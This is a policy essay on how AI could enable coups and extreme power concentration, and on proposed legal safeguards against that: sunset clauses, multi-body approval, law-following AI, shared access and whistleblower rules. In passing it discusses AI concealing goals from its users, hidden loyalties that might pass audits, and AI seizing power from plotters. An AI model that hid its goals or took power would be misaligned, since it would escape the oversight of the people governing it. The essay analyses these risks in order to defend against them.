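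| Step | Main support for it |
|---|---|
| A small force can take power if other units stand aside | Past coups |
| Officers tend to back the side they expect to win | Past coups and interviews |
| Refusals and delays can stop a takeover | Past cases, including Seoul in 2024 |
| AI can hide a goal from its users | Laboratory demonstrations |
| A hidden loyalty would survive expert audits | Forecast |
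| Armies will use fully autonomous forces widely | Forecast |
| One group will have far better AI than everyone else | Forecast from current trends |
| Someone could build an army in secret | Forecast without a precedent |

Even the first row should be read with caution. Forethought notes that 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and that ten soldiers carried out Ghana's coup of 1981. It also counts as a success the coup in Gabon, where about 150 soldiers overthrew President Léon M'ba. But French troops restored M'ba within days, so that coup failed by Powell and Thyne's seven-day rule. Small forces won in Dahomey and Ghana because thousands of other soldiers did not intervene. Plotters with a few hundred robots would still need the other soldiers in their country to stay in barracks, or a way to keep them there.

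### Ten armed units

Automating only part of a country's forces might make a coup much easier. Suppose a country has ten armed units, and plotters need six to take power. If people control all ten, the plotters must win over six. If five are automated and obey a commander who is in the plot, the plotters need to win over only one of the human units.

Suppose also that each human unit has a 20 per cent chance of joining, whatever the others do.

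| Automated units that obey the plotters | Human units needed | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 of 10 | 0.6% |
| 2 | 4 of 8 | 6% |
| 4 | 2 of 6 | 34% |
| 5 | 1 of 5 | 67% |
| 6 | None | 100% |

The human units are equally loyal in every row. The chance rises because each automated unit removes one group of people who might have refused. It rises unevenly, and automating the fifth unit nearly doubles it. An army that automated gradually could therefore go from fairly safe to very unsafe without any single decision looking dramatic.

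The example leaves out a lot, including logistics and command safeguards. Robots need fuel, ammunition and repairs, so an automated unit may still depend on people, such as mechanics, who could refuse to work. Armies can also require a second officer to approve orders. Suppose the five automated units act only with such approval, and the second officer also has a 20 per cent chance of going along. The plotters' chance then falls from 67 to about 13 per cent, because without him they have at most five units, too few to succeed.

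Rival AI systems would also help. If two of the five automated units came from a different supplier and stayed out of the plot, the plotters would need three of the five human units, and their chance would be about 6 per cent. If all five automated units reliably refused unlawful orders, the plotters could not get the six units they need. Automation therefore makes a coup easier or harder depending on whom the machines obey, and the tests of AI refusals described earlier give little reason to be confident about that.

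Assuming that human units decide independently probably understates the plotters' chances, because officers who saw five automated units seize the capital would be more likely to join the coup.

### Presidential power without human limits

A takeover might not need armed units. Rozenshtein (2025) argues in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* that human limitations constrained earlier expansions of presidential power, and that AI eliminates those constraints. The title refers to the unitary executive theory, which holds that the US Constitution gives the president control of the whole executive branch. Even if the courts accept this theory, a president still has to work through around two million civilian employees, who can delay, leak or resign.

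Governments also often use their legal powers sparingly because they lack staff, as Forethought points out. Suppose an agency may investigate any of 100,000 companies but has enough investigators for only 500 cases a year. A president who wanted to use it to punish critics could target very few of them. If AI did 95 per cent of the work on each case, the same staff could handle 10,000 cases a year, or one company in ten, without Congress or a court approving any new power.

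"Eliminates" seems too strong, though. Companies under investigation could use AI to defend themselves, and judges would still need time to hear the cases. The investigators would be much less free to object, but that freedom would disappear only if the president got rid of the remaining staff.

### Losing influence without a coup

People might also lose control of their governments without anyone planning it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states have served human interests largely because they needed human participation. Companies need workers, and governments need people to pay taxes and do the state's work. If AI does these jobs better, companies and governments that keep using people will lose out to those that don't.

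Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to ensure that its citizens were represented. A general strike would soon force a government to negotiate if taxes on wages supplied 80 per cent of its income, but the government could wait if they supplied only 5 per cent. Voters could try to protect themselves through regulation, but the companies that profited from automation would have more money to spend on influencing both voters and the state.

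Forethought compares this to the "resource curse", in which governments that live off oil or minerals become less accountable to their citizens. But Norway was already a firm democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. Governments also court pensioners' votes, which shows that people can have political influence without doing paid work. However, those governments still depend on other people's labour, so pensioners' influence may not be good evidence about a state that needs hardly anyone's labour.

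In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a scenario in which American elections continue and the candidate who offers the most generous material benefits wins. Voters accept this because they are getting richer. Behind the scenes, a handful of people decide foreign policy and investment and shape what everyone else believes. A law-abiding AI agent might have nothing to refuse in this scenario, and measures of democracy that rely heavily on elections could miss it.

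*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates how long gradual disempowerment would take. In the model, institutions neglect slow problems for visible crises until people can no longer contest what AI decides. This takes 15 to 20 years without safeguards and 25 to 35 years with the usual ones. But these figures follow from equations that Sahoo chose and did not test against the decline of any real institution. The simulation shows that his assumptions lead to this outcome, which is much weaker than showing that governments will follow the same path.

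### False alarms and missed enemies

In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, the political scientists Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) doubt that AI would serve rulers as well as these scenarios assume. Any system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold. A low threshold flags many innocent people and may provoke a backlash, while a high one misses real opponents. They argue that more data and better engineering cannot remove this dilemma, partly because real threats are rare and people change their behaviour when they are watched.

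Suppose a country of ten million people contains 1,000 active opponents of the ruler.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Share of opponents flagged | 90% | 50% |
| Share of other people flagged | 1% | 0.05% |
| Opponents flagged | 900 | 500 |
| Other people flagged | About 100,000 | About 5,000 |
| Flagged people who are opponents | 0.9% | 9% |

At either setting, more than nine in ten of the people flagged are harmless. Anastasopoulos and Lian think rulers respond by tightening control around sensitive moments and then abruptly loosening it, a cycle they call "threshold whiplash". Their main example is China in 2022, where local officials had enforced harsh COVID-19 controls for nearly three years. Protesters held up blank sheets of paper in November. The government yielded to the pressure and dropped many of the controls in December. However, the protests were mainly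 about lockdowns rather than an algorithm's mistakes, and the Communist Party stayed in power.

A ruler may also tolerate many false alarms if the people wrongly flagged belong to a minority that cannot easily fight back, because the errors then have few consequences for the government. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* describes how China combined biometric data, phone tracking and AI risk scores to monitor the Uyghurs in Xinjiang on an unprecedented scale.

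The dilemma is also milder for a ruler who mainly wants to prevent a coup. Suppose he watches only 5,000 officers, 50 of them disloyal. At the low threshold, the system would flag 45 disloyal officers and about 50 loyal ones, so nearly half of the flags would be correct. A frightened dictator might think it worth dismissing all 95. But purging many more loyal officers could provoke the rebellion he feared.

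Accurate suspicions help a regime only if somebody acts on them. Lian (2026) makes this point in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* about the police and soldiers who carry out a regime's coercion and can still shirk or disobey. China tried a system called Zero Trust, which compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. According to Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, local governments began to withdraw the system in 2019 under pressure from the officials it monitored.

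### Engineers as the new palace guard

Forethought would answer that robots could replace the police as well. Some governments say they want AI to take over at least some of the state's work. In 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years, and in 2025 a Russian minister said AI could replace half of the country's officials. These announcements don't show how much work AI does in either government now.

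Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier argue that rulers who automate will come to depend on a small group of engineers instead. The ruler cannot judge their technical work, so the engineers can influence which threats he sees. During a coup, they might deliver a warning a few hours late. Gunitsky and Schneier call them "digital praetorians", after the guards who protected Roman emperors and sometimes replaced them. Russia's government seems to know how much it needs such people. When IT specialists began leaving in 2022, it offered them subsidised mortgages and exempted them from conscription.

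Many autocracies would also have to rent AI from abroad, and a foreign supplier can withdraw it. In June 2026 an American export-control order barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models. Anthropic switched them off for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 30 June. A ruler whose police relied on those models would have lost access to them during that time.

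This protection is stronger the more engineers a ruler needs. If he needs 20, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of sabotaging him at the decisive moment, the chance that at least one does is 64 per cent. With three engineers it is 14 per cent. Forethought's worst scenarios assume AI that maintains and improves itself, which would reduce the number of engineers needed further. Gunitsky expects AI systems to need engineers for the foreseeable future, though he reports that one prominent researcher told him they would soon be fully autonomous. Anthropic's figures for 2026 suggest that the need for engineers could fall quickly at a frontier developer, but a ministry running old databases may need them for much longer.

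### An army that changes slowly

The American military is also very different from the army in the ten-unit example. *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026) draws on its author's experience commanding a company responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones and other equipment. Steckler thinks AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even if they controlled the internet and the power grid, because people operate the equipment and it is mostly offline. Today's "AI-enabled" drones still need crews to launch them. The military is also slow to adopt new technology, and its nuclear command system, for example, used floppy disks until 2019.

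Steckler argues against scenarios of takeover by rogue AI, but human plotters would have some advantages that rogue AI lacks. A president can order weapons openly and promote the officers who support automating them. Automating a few units near the capital might be enough. Steckler's evidence is strongest against scenarios in which all this happens within a year or two. A long war could shorten the delay, as Forethought fears, because commanders who think they are losing will accept weapons they would otherwise have tested for longer.

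### Plotters who lose control and rivals who catch up

Forethought accepts that plotters could unknowingly use AI with goals of its own, and that their coup might last only until the AI took power itself. This risk would deter plotters who saw it, but once a coup had succeeded, the old legal order would be gone whether the plotters or their AI held power.

It may also be hard for anyone to stay far ahead in AI, because capabilities tend to spread. Hugging Face, for instance, could turn to a Chinese model when commercial ones would not help it. A president with slightly better AI gains little if legislators, journalists and rival officials all have good AI too.

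Forethought replies that a short lead could matter much more if progress speeds up. Suppose a measure of AI capability doubles every year. A developer six months ahead has AI about 1.4 times as capable as its rivals' (2^0.5). If capability doubles every month, the same lead makes its AI 64 times as capable (2^6). Copying a model also doesn't supply the chips to run it, so a defender might have equally good AI but run only a thousandth as many copies. The argument that capabilities will spread is therefore stronger for today's pace of development than for the accelerating pace Forethought expects.

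### Putting a number on scenarios

*Paths to extreme power concentration*, published in Forethought's newsletter in November 2026 by the pseudonymous nonplus (2026), estimates an overall chance of about 23 per cent that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. This assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI reliably does what the people controlling it intend. If there is a 50 per cent chance that both assumptions hold, the risk from cases where they do is about 11.5 per cent, and any risk from cases where they don't would be added to that.

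Most of the 23 per cent involves a head of government. Routes led by an AI company's leader alone add up to only about 8 per cent, mainly because the company would have to get past its own government, which has the means to stop it. The most likely routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and a democratic leader teaming up with a leading AI company. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that such a partnership can break down, but also that a government can push hard for one.

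As nonplus acknowledges, the figures are partly gut estimates, and the model behind them takes more detailed gut estimates as its inputs. Small changes to these inputs can change the answer a lot. If a route needs six steps and each has a 70 per cent chance, the route has a 12 per cent chance (0.7^6). At 90 per cent per step, the chance is 53 per cent. Nobody has data that could distinguish 70 from 90 per cent for a step such as "the army adopts autonomous units without adequate safeguards".

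Steckler relies on this kind of multiplication when he argues that the worst scenarios are improbable because they require many unlikely steps. But the steps are not independent. A government that had already defied its courts would find it easier to weaken the safeguards on military AI. There may also be many routes to a takeover, and blocking one does not block the others. If four independent routes each had a 12 per cent chance of success, there would be a 40 per cent chance that at least one succeeded. The routes in these studies share several steps, so the combined chance would probably be lower.

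A scenario can still show that a safeguard has a gap without estimating a probability. The ten-unit example shows that a rule against automating the whole army is too weak if automating half of it is enough, but it can't show how likely anyone is to exploit the gap. Agreement between scenario studies doesn't add much confidence either, because few people write them. The 2025 report, Hadshar's interview and the 23 per cent estimate all have links to Forethought, and *Extreme power concentration*, a post on LessWrong, lists only two other organisations working on the subject.

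## Proposals for AI rules that survive a crisis

Scenario studies can expose gaps in AI rules. Many proposals for closing those gaps would give a government more power, but in many of the scenarios the government is the threat. People who work on AI policy therefore disagree about whether to give officials strong emergency powers over AI before an emergency begins.

### The case for preparing early

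Winter and Bullock argue that governments that start only once the dangers of AI are unmistakable will probably be too late, because building a competent regulator is slow. They want governments to begin now with reporting rules, testing and better security for model weights, which would cost taxpayers money but hardly burden companies. They would also let regulators update legal definitions faster than a legislature can amend a statute.

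Flexible definitions carry some of the same risk as emergency powers. Suppose a law covers every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, and a regulator can change that threshold. The regulator could bring a small but dangerous new model under the law within weeks. But a president could also tell the regulator to lower the threshold to cover a company that had criticised him, or raise it to exempt an ally.

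Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants binding limits sooner. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for developers to improve their models more slowly. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside each developer, a speed limit to stop AI from improving itself without human guidance, and control over the pace of frontier development generally. Amodei opposes a full pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

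Anthropic has begun to follow some of these proposals voluntarily. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. It will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on improving later ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". A company can also easily abandon a voluntary wait when a rival catches up, which is a good reason to require waits by law.

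Most of the five parts of Amodei's proposal are permanent duties rather than emergency powers. They could still make an emergency power safer, because the official deciding whether a model was dangerous could consult test results and people on site.

### Three bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills on frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by early December 2026.

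| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Trahan | Sen. Schiff | Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Before release | No binding federal safety standards | Developer needs government approval | Model must meet government standards |
| Limits on the pace of development | No | No | Yes |

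All three proposals would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, is the only one with a Republican sponsor. It would also let CAISI, the department's AI testing centre, cap how fast a developer's models improve and require a set level of human oversight, which could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

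Hashim and colleagues think the SAFE AI Act's biggest problem is delay, since most of its measures would start only after 18 months. The exception is the commerce secretary's power to order an emergency halt, which would begin almost at once. This creates a second problem, because for up to 18 months a member of the president's cabinet might be able to stop a developer's work without most of the system for checking his reasons in place. The sponsors promise due process and limit the power to "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Congress could go further and make early orders lapse within days unless a court confirmed them.

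A halt also has to work technically. The AI Kill Switch Act, announced in July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI*). Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that shutdown proposals in California and Congress leave open what evidence would justify a shutdown and whether anyone has rehearsed one. A vague trigger slows a shutdown in a real emergency, because officials argue over whether they may act, and it makes the power easier to abuse in a false one.

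### Fear as a reason for emergency rule

Kevin Frazier, who studied state continuity-of-government laws, now warns of the opposite danger, that growing fear of an AI catastrophe could make it normal for state and federal officials to invoke emergency powers before any emergency has occurred (*The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, 2026).

The American record gives him some support. Joshua Braver and Ilya Somin argue that many US emergency powers have become "near-blank checks" that the executive can use at will (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers*, 2026). A post on Notice & Comment adds that informal norms kept earlier presidents from using the most extreme of these powers, but that such norms don't protect against a leader who ignores them.

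Without an AI emergency law, the president would still have the older statutes, which are broader. A narrow law might restrain him more than no law, provided it also barred him from using the older powers for the same purpose. Congress tried this in 1978, when it made two sets of wiretapping rules the only lawful means of domestic surveillance. After the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush secretly authorised surveillance outside those rules, and his lawyers later argued that Congress had permitted it by authorising military force. The public learned of the programme only in 2005, so such a ban needs someone outside the executive who can see whether the president is obeying it.

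It is also hard to prove that using a preventive power was justified. Slate (2023), in *Crisis Government's Legitimacy Paradox*, points out that a government that prevents a catastrophe also prevents the event that would have shown it was right to act. If the commerce secretary halts a training run and nothing terrible happens, the halt may have saved many lives or been pointless.

Outsiders can retest a saved copy of a half-trained AI model, whereas they cannot check the secret warnings about terrorism that Ackerman refuses to accept. A law could require the secretary to preserve the copy and the original results, and to have a second team, chosen by a court or by Congress, repeat the tests within a week. Repeating the tests would expose invented results, but it would not settle every case, because experts can disagree about what a result implies for the real world.

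Anyone with the power to halt AI development could use it against every developer except one that cooperated with them. That could give a small group far better AI than everyone else, which is the danger Forethought fears most. Halting orders should therefore be based on a published threshold that applies to all developers, including any government project.

### China's four phases

China plans for AI emergencies within its general disaster system, whose four phases are prevention, warning, response and recovery. For many kinds of disaster, the system also grades alerts by colour, from blue to red, so that local officials know how seriously to take a warning. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) explains that Chinese authorities are extending the four phases to advanced AI but are still working out concrete measures for prevention and warning.

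The paper proposes filling this gap with frontier safety policies like those some developers already publish. A developer would test each model for dangerous abilities before release, and each level of danger would trigger measures agreed in advance. For instance, a model that could help an amateur make a known toxin might need tighter filters, and one that could help design a new pathogen might have to stay inside the company.

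Deciding this beforehand saves time and leaves officials less room to improvise new powers. The approach works best against accidents and criminals. China has no independent parliament or court that could end an emergency against the leadership's wishes, so the four phases offer little protection if the government misuses a warning. A democracy could borrow the graded responses and give someone outside the executive the power to end them.

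### What governments could not improvise

In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) try to identify what a government must be able to do in any AI crisis. They distrust plans built around the most likely danger. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and the resulting plans did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19.

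They assembled 28 scenarios, chosen for variety rather than likelihood, in four classes: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. The concentration-of-power scenarios differ in whether somebody intended the outcome, whether that person was authorised to use AI in that way, and whether the AI acted without human approval. They then listed 65 government capabilities, each an action paired with a target, such as containing a model already in use.

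For each capability in each scenario, a rater answers three yes-or-no questions:

- Does the scenario create a need for it?
- Could a competent government improvise it in time?
- Would the response fail without it?

The rater then scores the capability's effectiveness and side effects from 1 to 3. Mengesha and colleagues had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and they describe the results as illustrative.

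Governments generally needed to prepare all but one of the 13 capabilities before the crisis. Existing institutions could cope with parts of the biological and cyber scenarios, but governments seemed least able to improvise against loss of control and concentration of power. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once. If a government had a 90 per cent chance of having each one ready, and the chances were independent, it would have a 28 per cent chance of having all 12 ready (0.9^12).

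The pilot also compared several ways of setting priorities. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under most of them. When the researchers counted only capabilities that could decide the outcome, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 per cent of scenarios, while containing a deployed model qualified in 32 per cent, the highest share. They suggest starting with coordination because it costs little. A government could name a lead agency for each kind of crisis now, and check whether it has working contacts at the developers.

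The method fits concentration of power less well than the other three classes. It tests whether a competent government could use a capability, but the head of that government may be the person concentrating power, and would then control the lead agency and the means of shutting down data centres. The raters consider side effects but not who would give the orders. A planner could add a fourth question about whether the legislature or a court could use the capability without the executive's help. Today, they probably could not do so for most of the capabilities on the list.

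### Time limits on orders and exemptions

The safeguards that people have proposed address different failures, and their costs in speed differ too. The delays in this table are rough judgements.

| Safeguard | Failure it mainly addresses | Delay in a real emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clauses, rising majorities | Emergency powers that outlast the danger | None at first, then a vote at each renewal |
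| Approval by several bodies | Self-coups and invented emergencies | Hours or days |
| Law-following AI | AI-enabled coups | Seconds, or much longer if it wrongly refuses |
| Shared access to AI | A small group with far better AI | None if arranged beforehand |
| Published rules for government use | Gradual erosion | None |
| Whistleblower protection | Secret preparations | None |
| Duties in several jurisdictions | One government captured or disabled | Days or weeks if orders conflict |

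Sunset clauses have some political support. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *The Dangerous Normalization of Emergency Powers* reports that committees in both chambers of Congress approved the ARTICLE ONE Act in December 2024 with only one vote against. The Act would have ended national emergencies after 30 days unless Congress approved them, but Congress did not enact it. The best evidence that such limits can work comes from small cases, such as President Trump's 30-day control of Washington's police, which ended on time.

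A time limit is a good safeguard on emergency orders that halt AI work but a poor one on orders that grant exemptions. Suppose the commerce secretary mistakenly halts a training run for 30 days. The developer loses a month and carries on. Now suppose the president waives safety tests for 30 days, and on the second day a developer publishes the weights of an untested model. The waiver still expires on time, but anyone who downloaded the model keeps it. Exemptions therefore need somebody's approval before they begin.

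Requiring a larger majority for each extension of emergency powers has a similar limitation. Ackerman designed this rule for terrorism, where the panic usually fades, but a dangerous model is as dangerous after six months as it was on the first day. Once extending a halt on the model required 80 per cent of the Senate, 21 of the 100 senators could end the halt by blocking the extension. The emergency period should give the legislature time to pass an ordinary law on the model, which would need only an ordinary majority.

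A government could declare a new emergency on slightly different grounds the day after the old one ended. A statute can forbid a second declaration based on the same facts, but someone independent of the government then has to decide whether the facts are the same.

### Agreement from several bodies

If one official cannot be trusted to decide alone, a law could require agreement from, say, the commerce secretary, a special court and a committee of Congress on which the opposition has half the seats. Suppose each body independently approves 90 per cent of justified requests in time and 30 per cent of abusive ones. The table shows what happens if the president controls some of the bodies and they approve any abusive request he makes.

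| Rule | Justified requests approved | Abusive requests approved | If he controls one body | If he controls two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three must agree | 73% | 3% | 9% | 30% |
| Any two must agree | 97% | 22% | 51% | 100% |

Requiring all three bodies to agree prevents most abuse but would block more than a quarter of justified requests. Requiring only two rarely blocks a justified request, but it lets a president who controls two of the bodies get any request approved. One compromise is to let any two bodies start a measure for a week and require all three to extend it, so that a mistake in either direction would be short.

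The numbers are invented, and the assumption of independence is optimistic, because the same crisis can frighten both judges and legislators. The case histories also suggest that a body's membership matters less than whether the executive can stop it from meeting. Hindenburg could dissolve the Reichstag, whereas Yoon had to send soldiers to stop the National Assembly from meeting, and they failed. A court or committee with power over AI emergencies should be able to meet at any hour, by secure video if necessary, and its members should keep their seats until the emergency ends.

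Independence also depends on who does the testing. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) noted that a proposed requirement for tests before release would bind developers only to the extent that CAISI has the staff to keep up with every new model. It thought government testing might be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors, since there are only about five frontier developers. Government testers are more independent of the companies but less independent of the president. The private testers in the MONITOR and FRONTIER bills would be open to company influence if developers chose and paid them. Using both kinds of tester, and publishing any disagreement between them, would make it harder to pressure either.

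### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue for law-following AI in a 2025 law review article. They worry about "AI henchmen", agents that obey the people they work for but have no fear of prison and no conscience. A human henchman may hesitate to break the law because it applies to him personally. They suggest that the law should place duties directly on AI agents, even without giving them rights, and that developers should design agents to refuse orders that breach those duties. Governments could begin with the agents they buy for their own use.

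Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups recommends several supporting measures. Independent teams would examine models, training data and code for hidden loyalties. Developers would keep unrestricted versions of their models secure even from their own senior executives. Armies would buy AI from more than one supplier, and no single person would direct enough military AI to stage a coup. The case for the supplier rule is the clearest, as the example of the ten armed units showed.

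Tests of existing models only partly support these proposals, because even the best models often comply when a request looks like office work. Emergencies make it harder to know when to refuse, since an agent cannot easily tell a valid decree from an invalid one.

Designers could make this easier by giving agents a simple signal to rely on, like the Assembly's vote in Seoul. A legislature could have its own cryptographic key, a secret code that lets it sign messages nobody else can forge. Government agents would stop any emergency task when they received a signed message that the legislature had ended the emergency. An agent would then only have to check a signature, not settle a constitutional argument. Nobody has tried this, and plotters could steal the key or cut the agents off from the network. In case they are cut off, agents could also stop if they received no signed renewal for a set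 number of days.

A government that controlled the computers could replace a model that refused its orders. Replacing it takes time and involves people who may object, so refusals are a stronger safeguard against a takeover that must succeed overnight than against one spread over years. Since the D.C. Circuit's ruling on Anthropic, suppliers also have a commercial reason not to offer models that refuse. Congress could remove much of that reason by requiring the refusals in procurement law.

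### Access for those who have to resist

Forethought also wants developers to share their best AI with several independent groups, so that nobody has exclusive access. The legislature, courts, auditors and opposition parties would get each new model at the same time as the executive, with enough computing power to use it. Legislators could then use the models to examine thousands of pages of emergency orders in an evening, or to look for hidden instructions in the government's systems.

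There is little direct evidence for this. Hugging Face's trouble with the safeguards on commercial models suggests that formally equal access may not be enough. Before a crisis begins, defenders need model versions suited to defence.

An executive could undermine the arrangement by classifying the newest model as secret or by cutting the legislature's budget for computing. Sharing also creates a security risk in ordinary times, because each additional group with access gives spies another place to steal or misuse the model. Giving outsiders access to a model that stays on the developer's computers, instead of a copy of the weights, would lower this risk, but whoever controlled the developer could then switch the access off.

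### Published rules and people who report breaches

Most AI laws restrain companies. Londono (2026) writes in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and that this threatens free expression. Forethought proposes rules for legitimate government use of AI, including one that official AI should not serve partisan interests. A government could publish these rules together with the standing instructions it gives its models, and show any secret parts to a legislative committee that includes the opposition.

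Publishing AI rules helps for the same reason a public broadcast helps in a coup, because people know that others have received the same message. An official told to have an AI agent compile a list of journalists can compare the order with a rule that her colleagues have also read. In Lima in 2022, the army and police could cite the constitution's rule on dissolving Congress in their joint statement. There is little evidence that published AI rules help, but the Pentagon's effort to remove Anthropic's two contractual limits suggests that rules may matter even when nobody can technically enforce them.

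A government can secretly break published rules while appearing to follow them, so someone has to report the violations. Winter and Bullock propose protecting employees of frontier developers from retaliation when they report dangers to public safety or national security to suitable government offices. California's SB 53 already protects some employees of large developers, and an earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, contained whistleblower protections, according to DLA Piper's *US Federal*.

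These protections work better against a reckless company than a reckless government, because the government may control the office that receives the report. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who investigate wrongdoing inside federal agencies. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the officials. Whistleblowers should therefore be able to choose between several recipients, including at least one in the legislature, and the law should protect soldiers and civil servants as well as engineers.

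The value of whistleblower protection depends on how many people know about a plot. Suppose protection raises each person's chance of reporting it from 2 to 5 per cent. If 50 people know, the chance that at least one reports it rises from 64 to 92 per cent. If AI has reduced the group to five, the chance rises only from 10 to 23 per cent. Requiring people in different departments to approve large uses of computing power would help whistleblowing by keeping more people informed.

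### Duties in several jurisdictions

If one government's regulator fails, another's may still work. Commentators disagree about whether American states should be able to provide this backup. *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid* (Arnold and Amdur, 2026) argues that Congress, not the states, must control AI because it is so central to national security and foreign relations. *The Myth of Inevitability* (Rubenstein, 2026) counters that unless Congress acts, states have an opportunity and perhaps a moral duty to protect their people.

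The practical dispute is over preemption, where a federal law overrides state laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework proposed so far, but judged that it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. The Foundation for American Innovation explains that an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act, the successor to that bill, would have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. The December versions of the three bills leave stronger state laws in place. Amodei also wants any federal law to be mainly a minimum standard, with states free to go further in most areas.

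State laws have an advantage in court because a state can more easily establish its right to sue when a president overrides its law. A member of the public usually cannot sue when a president exempts a developer from safety tests. Illinois, by contrast, got the courts to block the National Guard's deployment to Chicago.

A national government can override a state's. Papen removed Prussia's government by decree even though it commanded Germany's largest police force. State regulators are easier to override than police, and the biggest AI developers could comply with a federal government friendly to them while the legal dispute was still unresolved.

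A president has no authority over foreign regulators. If an American developer released a model without testing it, the European Commission could restrict the model, and the developer might lose European customers. But the Commission could not enter a data centre in Texas. Mengesha and colleagues note that cutting off computing power is easier for the country where the computers are. The American export order of June 2026, which led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide, shows how much power that country has over everyone else.

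Overlapping duties can also conflict. If an AI agent were spreading through hospital networks, one government might order its developer to shut the model down while another ordered the developer to keep it running so that hospitals could repair their systems. Governments could agree beforehand that an order to contain a model takes effect everywhere for 48 hours while they consult. A hostile government could use that rule to interrupt a rival's AI repeatedly, so the agreement would have to limit how many such orders each government can issue and require it to show the others its evidence.
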